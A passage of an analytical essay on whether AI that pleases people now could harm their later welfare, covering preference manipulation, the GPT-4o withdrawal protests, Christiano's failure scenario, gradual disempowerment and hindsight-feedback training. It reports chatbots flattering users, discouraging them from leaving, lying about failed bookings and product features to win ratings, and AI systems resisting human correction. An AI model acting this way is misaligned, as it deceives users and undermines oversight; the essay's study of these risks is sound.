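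That odd result arises partly because the scores cover only what happens to her. She might object to someone changing her tastes, whatever she ends up doing in the evenings. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can also score changes in their own wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) had already called for research on people's preferences about such changes in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, where they also distinguish permissible changes from manipulation.

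The mathematics alone isn't enough to make that distinction. A man who dreads swimming, gets pushed into a class and comes to love it could have the same scores as Bob, yet many people would be pleased for him. The examples are also tiny, and the researchers assume that the system knows exactly how people's wants change. They prove that each way of judging can fail, but they don't measure how often real chatbots influence people like this.

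### Wants that shrink to fit

The assistant in the piano example strengthened one of the woman's desires, but it could also have weakened one. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unknowingly cut down to fit what they can get. He contrasted them with wants that people deliberately train themselves out of, as a Stoic might.

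The economist Amartya Sen described a 1944 survey near Calcutta, just after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health much less often than widowers, but he did not conclude that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in rural India without a reliable supply of clean water, who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them they could expect better. Both argued that policymakers should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they say they are.

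Suppose the assistant persuades the woman that playing isn't worth the trouble, so that its value to her falls from 10 to 2 while listening stays at 4. Lessons are now worth 1. A system that maximised her total score would have no reason to do this, because she would get 4 from listening instead of the 5 she could have had from lessons. But a system that minimised the gap between what she has and what she most wants would cut that gap from 6 to 0. People probably complain partly because of such gaps, so training a chatbot to reduce complaints could, in principle, reward it for lowering people's ambitions.

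Adapting one's preferences to what is possible isn't always a loss. If a violinist injures her hand and comes to love conducting, few people would want her to go on longing for the violin. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, argues that many such preferences are rational, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them on reflection. Her endorsement is a weaker test when she reflects with the same chatbot that changed her mind.

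Giving people back an option they lacked helps show whether they really don't want it. If a man says he no longer needs friends, and still says so after a few months when company is easy to find, he may really prefer solitude. If he changes his mind, he had probably just got used to being alone.

### Socioaffective alignment

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have mostly treated people's goals as fixed before the conversation starts. They propose instead socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other. A long relationship with a chatbot can change both what a user wants and how she perceives what she gets, in which case the developer is trying to meet goals that its own product keeps changing.

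They are particularly concerned about "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's wants and perceptions so that it scores well in the short run, at the expense of the user's wellbeing. Examples include flattery and discouraging people from leaving, as Replika's chatbots have done when users tried to delete the app. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it, which makes it harder to notice.

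Kirk and colleagues use a psychological theory to decide what a relationship with an AI should promote. According to the theory, people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, meaning a sense of belonging. Needs are harder for a chatbot to change than wants, because someone may still need company after she has stopped wanting it. If we judge by needs, we can therefore count some losses that the user no longer minds.

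But needs can conflict. Piano lessons might meet the woman's need for competence, but her need for autonomy is a reason to leave the choice to her. A developer that acts on what people need and ignores what they say they want can be accused of paternalism.

### Steering people for their own good

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. He thought people usually know their own circumstances best and develop judgement by using it. But if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

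Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, which means interfering only when a choice isn't properly the person's own, for example because she is misinformed or confused. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that she makes freely and knowing the facts. A chatbot that tells someone her business plan has a flaw does neither, because it gives her a reason and leaves the decision to her. Refusing to help her write to the bank, purely to protect her savings, would be hard paternalism if she understood the risk.

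Mill's rule is harder to apply when the helper shapes the choice. A developer has to give its chatbot some tone and some way of ending a conversation, and both affect what users do next. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar point about a cafeteria, which has to put something at the front of the counter. They argued that it should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving every dish available.

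The economist Robert Sugden objects that this test often has no answer. Suppose a customer takes fruit when the fruit is in front and cake when the cake is in front. Thaler and Sunstein seem to assume that she has a stable preference for one of them, hidden by lapses of attention and self-control. Sugden sees no reason to expect that. Her preference may depend on how she comes across them, in which case correcting her mistakes won't reveal a stable one.

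Sunstein conceded part of this in a 2018 article. He said the test works when people have clear preferences beforehand or want help with self-control, but may not give a single answer when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. The campaign for listening is such a nudge. After it, the woman would judge herself better off listening, but if nobody had interfered, she would judge herself better off with lessons.

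Sugden would rather give people opportunities than try to work out what they really want. That protects the woman from an assistant that hides the piano lessons, but protects her less from one that leaves the lessons available and makes her stop wanting them.

### Judging the assistant instead of the outcome

Tan and colleagues propose that developers design a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, instead of treating users' preferences as the target. They say everyone affected should help to set those standards. Such an assistant would admit that it doesn't know for certain what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without trying to optimise her life. It would let her values change through exploration and reflection, but it wouldn't manipulate them, and it would refuse to help her harm other people.

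This departs less from current practice than it may seem. As Tan and colleagues point out, developers often ask paid raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than what the raters want for themselves. Preferences still matter as information about the person the assistant is helping. Tan and colleagues think optimising for a user's preferences can work well enough for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip.

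By this standard, the assistant in the piano example should tell the woman that lessons fail half the time, ask how much she would mind if hers did, and play her recordings if she wants them. Campaigning until she forgets about lessons would be wrong even if she ended up delighted. This conclusion doesn't require choosing between the 9 to 5 comparison and the 4 to 5 comparison.

The proposal still needs an account of which influences count as manipulation, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious one. It also judges how the assistant behaved rather than how the woman's life went. An assistant can behave impeccably and still leave people worse off, and a manipulative one can occasionally do someone good, so judging an AI's behaviour doesn't settle whether it makes later welfare worse.

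### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the old one. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Users protested the model's removal so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days for paying subscribers.

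*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the days around the withdrawal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for things like creative work. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others objected to losing the choice, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate and says, "I know what you want!"

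The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they show what committed protesters thought and may not represent other users. But the grief wasn't confined to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would treat adults like adults, but that this would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*. In Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he worries about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)".

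The words in brackets are Thaler and Sunstein's test, and Sugden's objection applies to them. A user who has spent a year with GPT-4o may define her wellbeing differently than she did before, and the phrase "what they really want" assumes there is a settled fact about that.

#### The case for respecting the attachment

The protesters had far more evidence to judge by than someone who clicks a thumbs-up after one reply. Many had used GPT-4o for months and could compare their lives with and without it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said it had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. About 10,000 people upvoted the post. OpenAI didn't know this person's circumstances, and Mill would say it had no right to overrule them for their own good.

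Many of the complaints had nothing to do with attachment and were the kind people make when a company discontinues ordinary software. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation. In Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, users questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had managed the change reasonably.

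Neither Mill's rule nor Sugden's emphasis on opportunity obliges a company to keep selling a product, since a sale needs a willing seller. But users had built habits and relationships around a product that OpenAI encouraged them to use. OpenAI then withdrew it without giving them time to prepare, and even someone who thinks the attachment was unhealthy can object to that.

#### The case against

GPT-4o may have helped to shape users' judgement in its favour. Alice, too, would protest if someone replaced her soothing assistant with one that kept reminding her about vegetables. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that users' attachment is a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A developer that keeps the models its users defend most strongly will tend to keep those that create the strongest attachment.

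How upset people are to lose something is also a poor measure of how much good it was doing them. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, people grew more attached even as they felt less understood.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* goes further and suggests reading the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. That is too sweeping, given how many posts were about work. Grief also doesn't show that people were wrong about the benefits, since people grieve for good friends too.

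#### What the protests can show

The protests are good evidence that the sudden withdrawal hurt people, but they don't show whether GPT-4o had been good for them, because users could plead for the return of a harmful companion as well as a helpful one. People who had given it up and felt better had little reason to post. Neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's wellbeing. A better test would follow users for months after they lost access and compare them with similar users who kept it.

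The four judges could also disagree about a single user. Someone who signed up for help with spreadsheets may never have wanted an AI companion, but may have enjoyed nearly every conversation and may now say it saved her life. The most important question for her later welfare is what she would think if she knew how the year would have gone without it, and neither she nor OpenAI can answer that from the transcripts.

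OpenAI soon faced a harder version of the problem. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Doing this during a user's psychotic episode resembles Mill's example of pulling back a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. But if a user is sad about her father's death and wants to talk to GPT-4o about him, switching models is hard paternalism unless she has agreed to it in advance.

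OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates demand because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. Even so, 0.1 per cent of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people.

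Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, but Wu notes that within days it withdrew the version that was updated to match ChatGPT's, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. One user had told OpenAI that her companion "Rui" wasn't himself on any other model, so an older GPT-4o may not have worked as a replacement.

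Lai recommends that companies plan for such endings, for example by offering archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These would soften the loss without requiring anyone to decide whether the relationship was good. But companies eventually retire nearly every model, so people who become attached to a chatbot can be harmed when they lose it, even if it was good for them until then.

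## Whether contented people could end up with a worse future

Users who lost GPT-4o knew what was gone and could ask for it back. But a society could lose something that few of its members would miss, such as its ability to notice and correct its mistakes. People might then stay content for decades while their society's long-run prospects got worse. This worry depends on several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

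### Christiano's argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life.

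People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than ones that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search huge numbers of strategies for whatever raises a score. In his story, companies, police forces and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that do this. The police, for example, aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and eventually achieve both by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

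For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. But society becomes too complicated for them to keep doing this unaided, so they rely on more AI, which also pursues something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time. In 2021, Christiano told the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan that he pictured humanity as a rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates and can't find out why nothing happens.

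Christiano is describing what could happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want it to do. His argument covers many kinds of measure. Applied to a society that AI keeps happy, it needs four premises:

- Capable AI systems pursue what people measure.
- People measure contentment, but they don't measure society's ability to notice and fix its mistakes.
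- Contented people press less for corrections.
- Some losses become irreversible before anyone corrects them.

Even if each of the four premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 24 per cent chance that all four were true.

### Do AI systems pursue what people measure?

There is good evidence that today's AI systems often win approval while making outcomes worse. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, it learned to lie about failed bookings because lying earned better ratings. It is less clear that more capable systems will do this on a scale that changes society.

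*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) uses a historical example to raise a doubt. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a wide class of optimisation problems practical to solve. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list of foods, it recommended 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

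Dantzig used a powerful new method to plan his diet but specified the goal badly, and the resulting diet included drinking vinegar. He rejected it because he could see that it was absurd before he ate anything. People may be just as quick to reject an AI system that pursues the wrong goal if the failure is as obvious. But if a chatbot raised life satisfaction by teaching people to expect less of their friends, the survey results would look like a success. Dantzig's diet is therefore good evidence that people catch obvious failures, but weak evidence that they catch failures that improve the figures they use to check for them.

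Developers can also choose better measures. Therabot's team judged it by people's symptoms weeks later, and YouTube stopped ranking videos purely by clicks. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether people can keep making them as AI takes over more of the work.

### What societies measure

A developer can find out within a day whether users like a new chatbot, and within a month whether they are more satisfied with their lives. Finding out whether a country has become worse at correcting its mistakes takes much longer. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden rates countries every year on how well their elections, courts and news media work, mostly by asking experts. But these ratings change slowly and for many reasons, so they would be little help in choosing between two versions of a chatbot.

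Some people do measure a society's ability to correct itself, but contentment can be measured much faster and more cheaply. That difference is enough for the argument, because people will usually give an optimiser the faster, cheaper measure.

Turning the slower measures into targets could make them unreliable too. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity. The figures affected officers' promotion and pay, and officers responded by failing to record crimes. Clarke, relying on a podcast, says that when reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, officers estimated the real fall at about 40 per cent.

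The officers themselves said that crime still fell, and people did discover the false reports. Clarke suggests that such tampering may be harder to catch when AI systems do it, because their workings are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains. He thought a single system that replaced a whole police department might be harder to understand than the department, but he expected AI to replace individual people first.

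### Do contented people press less for change?

People who are unhappy with their lives seem more willing to remove those in charge. George Ward (2020), in *Happiness and Voting*, found that governing parties in Europe did better in elections when people were more satisfied with their lives, and that life satisfaction predicted the results better than the usual economic figures. Gallup recorded falling life satisfaction in Egypt and Tunisia in the years before the 2011 uprisings, even though both economies were growing.

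People may be satisfied because the government is doing well, in which case they are right to keep it. The worry about AI requires that happiness from an unrelated source makes people more tolerant of bad government. In 2010, Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported that a win by the local college football team shortly before a US election raised the governing party's vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Fowler and Montagnes argued in 2015 that this was probably a chance result, because professional football games had no such effect. The premise is plausible but close to conjecture.

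A delay could still matter a lot. Suppose salt is seeping into a town's wells and lowers residents' average life satisfaction by 0.1 points a year. Residents demand action once it is a full point below its original level, which happens in year 10. If an AI companion makes everybody one point happier from the start, they don't demand action until year 20. The town then loses its wells if engineers can save them only in the first fifteen years.

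The town would avoid this if somebody tested the water and residents acted on the result. Contentment is most dangerous where unhappiness is the only sign that something is wrong. Societies also have scientists, auditors, courts and journalists to find problems, and they can do so in a cheerful country as long as people pay attention to them.

### The case that happier people govern themselves better

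Contented people may even pay more attention to politics. *Life Satisfaction and Political Participation* (Flavin and Keane, 2012) found that Americans who were more satisfied with their lives were more likely to vote and to take part in politics in other ways. The difference was comparable to that between more and less educated people. This is a correlation, and good health and a secure job may make it easier both to enjoy life and to vote. But if contentment generally made citizens passive, we would expect the opposite result.

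Part of the link is probably causal. Someone with severe depression may not have the energy to read about a planning dispute, let alone attend the meeting. If an AI helps her recover, she will be more able to take part in her town's decisions. People who aren't worried about next month's rent also find it easier to care about the next thirty years.

Discontent doesn't always lead to useful corrections, either. Christiano expects large populist pushes for reform in his scenario but thinks most would be misdirected, because people would sense that something was wrong without knowing what. A calmer public might act more slowly but be better at working out what to do.

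Whether contented people end up with a worse future depends largely on how the AI makes them happier. Treating depression restores abilities that people need as citizens. Flattery improves their mood without restoring those abilities, and may make them more confident in opinions they ought to check. Both could raise a life satisfaction score by the same amount, so the score wouldn't show which political effect to expect.

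### Gradual disempowerment

People also need the power to bring about change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose that power without any AI system seizing it.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

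If AI does most of the work, states and companies depend less on people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier for them to replace more people. A firm or country that refuses to replace people with AI risks losing out to those that do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. Suppose consumers account for 70 per cent of spending in an economy, roughly the US figure. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 14 per cent, they spend twice as much as before, but the share of the economy that responds to what they buy falls by four fifths. They would probably report, correctly, that life had improved.

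In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. For example, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy while entertainment stayed cheap and plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

The first outcome is mostly a lost opportunity, because people live at least as well as they do now but can no longer direct the new wealth towards what they care about, while the second is a harm. The argument is weakest in moving from the first to the second, since it requires people who are rich and free to vote to miss the change or fail to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area weakens people's ability to resist in the others, but they support this mainly with reasoning about incentives.

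### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind treat people as onlookers. He says the scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that limits it, such as protest. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

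He also doubts that AI would affect every country the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. If some countries kept their ability to change course, others could learn from them. Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily, which would limit how long it could serve as an example.

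Jedlička's examples suggest that the public is unlikely to stay passive when a technology takes away people's work. But those protesters had lost income or expected to, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. People who stay comfortable would have less to protest about, so his objection is stronger against scenarios in which people become poor than against one in which they become richer and happier while losing influence.

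Some contented people might also resist attempts to correct the problem. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who depend on AI companies for their jobs and defend those companies politically. The users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o were demanding more access to an AI system, and they organised quickly and got results.

### How a loss could become permanent

A mistake that people correct after twenty years may do harm, but it needn't affect the next thousand. The long-run worry therefore depends on lock-in, a state of society that becomes very hard to reverse. Clarke points out that Christiano's original essay doesn't make clear why people couldn't change course, and suggests several reasons.

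Competition could keep everyone using a system they would collectively prefer to limit, and companies that profit from it could lobby against regulation. People might also honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the measures the AI systems were optimising would look excellent. These obstacles better explain a delay in fixing the problem than a permanent loss.

Dependence on AI could last longer. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would question the research and look for ways to modify the grid, but they almost certainly wouldn't switch the power off. Society might come to depend on AI in the same way, and once most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, it would probably close the schools that train human ones. Human skills could also fade. On a small scale, the doctors in Poland already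 seem to have become worse at finding growths without AI.

Still, dependence on AI explains why people would keep using it, but not why they would keep using a version that served them badly. YouTube, for example, changed how it ranked clips without anyone having to give up online video. In his conversation with Filan, Christiano gave a further reason. AI systems doing most of the world's work, including running its armies, could stop people from changing them. That would be a lock-in, but it assumes that the systems have goals that conflict with people's and enough power to get their way. Such systems could resist change whether or not the public was content.

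Clarke argues from history that lock-in is plausible. The Māori were the only people in New Zealand in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and no tribe could safely refuse guns while its rivals were buying them. But the British used the land they bought to bring in more settlers, and later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872, the British had a large share of control over the country's future.

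Clarke's other examples include farming, which may have made people less healthy but spread because farming communities grew larger and overpowered their neighbours. After a few generations, farmers were too numerous to live by hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten many of the skills.

These examples are good evidence that short-term gains can lead to lasting losses of control, but they offer little evidence that contentment caused those losses. The Māori fought a series of wars to keep their land, and lost to a stronger power. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive.

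### Desired dystopias

A loss could also become permanent without AI systems resisting anybody, because people might be able to reverse it but never want to. Christiano told Filan that if society goes down a bad path, you are "by construction now happy with where you are", because your wants have changed along the way. He was describing a risk that could remain even if AI did what people asked.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a bad future that most people want and can't escape. He distinguishes it from inescapable dystopias that nobody wants and those that a small group forces on everyone else. His examples of desired dystopias include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one in which people replace themselves with machines that turn out to have no feelings.

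The first example would be bad even if happiness were all that mattered. Suppose a billion contented people depended on the labour of ten billion conscious machines that were suffering, but sincerely believed the machines felt nothing. Surveys would show high life satisfaction only because they excluded the machines.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a future most people today would find wonderful, with abundance, freedom and very little human suffering, could fall far short of the best one available. They suggest that a future's value may depend on many factors that multiply together, so one serious moral mistake could eliminate most of that value.

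In an invented example, a society's value depends on five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. The society scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on how it treats animals. It achieves about 7 per cent of the possible value if the factors are multiplied, and 74 per cent if they are averaged. The result therefore depends heavily on whether success in one area can make up for failure in another. Most people probably think it can to some extent, at least when the failure isn't cruelty on a huge scale.

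A future could also fall short of the best possible one and still be better than the present. Clarke lists four views of what Christiano's scenario would be like, ranging from extinction to a world much better than today's. Clarke thinks Christiano had a fairly good future in mind, in which people are better off than now but have only a small share of influence over what happens next. That future would be far worse than it could have been, but the people living in it might reasonably be glad that their ancestors had built AI.

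### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument that something could be missing from a contented society even if its contentment lasted and nobody outside it suffered. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, she would come out briefly to choose her next experiences.

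Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug into a machine for life, even if it gave them any experience they wanted, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they are, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality. If they are right to refuse, experiences can't be all that matters.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this intuition in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Even when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half wanted to leave.

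If people cared mainly about reality, most of them would have chosen to leave the machine, at least when the real life was in Monaco. The results suggest that many people refuse Nozick's offer partly because they prefer the life they know. The groups were small and the choice was imaginary, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, about half said they would give up everything familiar for an unknown life only because it was real, which is hard to explain if reality doesn't matter to them at all.

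De Brigard's experiment suggests that people already living in a pleasant illusion might not agree to leave it, even if they would never have agreed to enter. This is a reason to expect that a society in such an illusion would stay there, although it also weakens the argument that the society has lost something.

A hedonist can accept that people would refuse to plug in but deny that this is strong evidence against hedonism. People may refuse because they doubt that the machine would keep working, feel that they owe something to their families, or recoil from the electrodes. Caring about reality also tends to make people happier in ordinary life, since those who ignore it get hurt, so the habit might persist even where it no longer helps. On this view, the person in the tank has the better life if it is more pleasant overall.

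Even a hedonist wouldn't necessarily want everybody to plug in. A society living in tanks couldn't maintain the power supply, stop an epidemic or help anyone suffering outside. If contentment makes a society fragile, a hedonist can object, as anyone else can, that the contentment may not last.

Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* describes a loss without any illusion. A magic earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than what she would have done on her own, and she never regrets taking it. The earring starts with important decisions, moves on to breakfast, and ends by directing individual muscle movements. Its wearers become rich, have large and happy families, and are loved by their communities. When they die, a sage finds that the parts of their brains responsible for higher thought have wasted away.

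The wearers really do succeed, so the story isn't about a false measure. A hedonist should recommend the earring, and so might anyone who judges by what people want afterwards. An objective list theorist can say that the wearers lost something when they stopped developing or using their own judgement, even though none of them minded. The earring first tells each wearer that they would be better off taking it off, so Alexander evidently wants readers to suspect that something has gone wrong.

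In a society where everyone wore the earring, a person whose earring broke could ask her neighbours for help, but if every earring broke on the same day, nobody would know what to do.

### How discounting decides the sum

If contentment does lead to a lasting loss, we have to compare benefits now with losses that fall mostly on people not yet born to decide whether the gain was worth it. Suppose AI makes people better off by 10 units a year for 50 years, then leaves society worse off by 1 unit a year for the next 1,000. The total loss of 1,000 units is twice the total gain of 500.

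Economists often discount future effects, counting them for less the later they happen. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, they divide an effect $n$ years from now by $1.02^n$, so a loss in 100 years counts for about a seventh as much as the same loss today. The table shows the totals at different rates.

| Discount rate per year | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 487 | 601 |
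| 0.5% | 441 | 155 |
| 1% | 392 | 61 |
| 2% | 314 | 19 |

The gain and the loss are equal at a discount rate of about 0.15 per cent. At 2 per cent, the loss would be worth only about 19 units even if it lasted for ever. To outweigh the gain, it would have to be about 17 units a year, which is more than the gain was in any year. Anyone who discounts wellbeing at 2 per cent has therefore nearly settled the question before looking at any evidence about AI.

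Whether to discount future welfare depends on the reason for doing it. Economists discount money partly because people will probably be richer later, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That doesn't apply here, because the units already measure how well off people are. Another reason is simple impatience, but a year of misery in 2500 is as bad for the person living through it as a year of misery now. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that counting later enjoyments for less than earlier ones was "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree.

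A better reason is that humanity may die out first. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year for unrelated reasons, the expected totals are roughly those in the second row of the table, and the loss is still larger than the gain. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next century. If all of that risk were a risk of extinction and it never changed, it would equal about 0.18 per cent a year, and the gain would be slightly larger than the loss. But Ord hopes that the risk will fall if humanity gets through the next century or so.

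The chance that people will reverse the problem also reduces the expected loss, but not the gain. Suppose that we don't discount and extinction is impossible, but people have a 1 per cent chance each year of noticing the problem and reversing it. The expected loss then falls from 1,000 to about 100, well below the gain of 500. The loss would exceed the gain only if the yearly chance of reversal were less than about 1 in 630. Somebody who gives future people full weight can therefore still think the gain is worth having, unless the loss is almost impossible to undo or is much larger than 1 unit a year.

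## Training, testing and regulating for later outcomes

People can reverse a loss only if somebody notices it. Developers could look for losses during training by collecting ratings after users know how an answer turned out, and before and after release by following users for months. Governments could require these checks, but most current laws regulate particular features of chatbots instead.

### Ratings given after the result is known

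*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested hindsight feedback, which means rating advice after seeing what it led to. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one or none.

In ordinary preference training, the shopper rates the conversation before learning whether the television has 8K resolution, whereas with hindsight feedback the shopper rates it afterwards. Collecting thousands of hindsight ratings from real people would require many of them to buy the wrong television, so the researchers used a larger language model to simulate the shoppers and the results, and collected 10,000 comparisons for training.

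Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a £500 television scored 0.8 if another suitable one cost £400. The 0.8 reflects the £100 the buyer could have saved, while a negative score means the buyer was worse off than if they had bought nothing.

With ordinary training, simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both improved. The researchers then had 200 real people make imaginary purchases with the help of one of the two chatbots:

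| | Ordinary training | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the result, so an ordinary A/B test would have missed the difference. On average, users of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

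The simulated results can discourage lying even if they aren't perfectly accurate, because they depend on which television the shopper bought, not on what the chatbot said about it. The chatbot therefore can't improve them by exaggerating.

It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can reliably simulate the year after someone resigns from her job. Hindsight also doesn't help if the chatbot has changed what the user wants. Training on shopping alone did little to reduce sycophancy. On a standard test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685 and the one trained with hindsight feedback scored 0.667.

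### Asking real users again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from real users. They built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel or homework. If a user later opens an email that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension displays the conversation again and prompts the user for new ratings.

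Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

This is weak evidence that trust usually falls. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The study is more useful for showing that developers can collect such ratings. In two days people can find out that a policy no longer exists, but that is too soon to tell whether a career change was wise.

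### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose a user's life satisfaction falls by a point over a year in which she received 1,000 answers from a chatbot, changed jobs and broke up with her partner. A developer who wants to train on that result has to decide which answers, if any, contributed to the fall, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Late outcomes are sparse, because a year yields one rating and many users never give it. They are also noisy, because most of what happens to a user has nothing to do with the chatbot.

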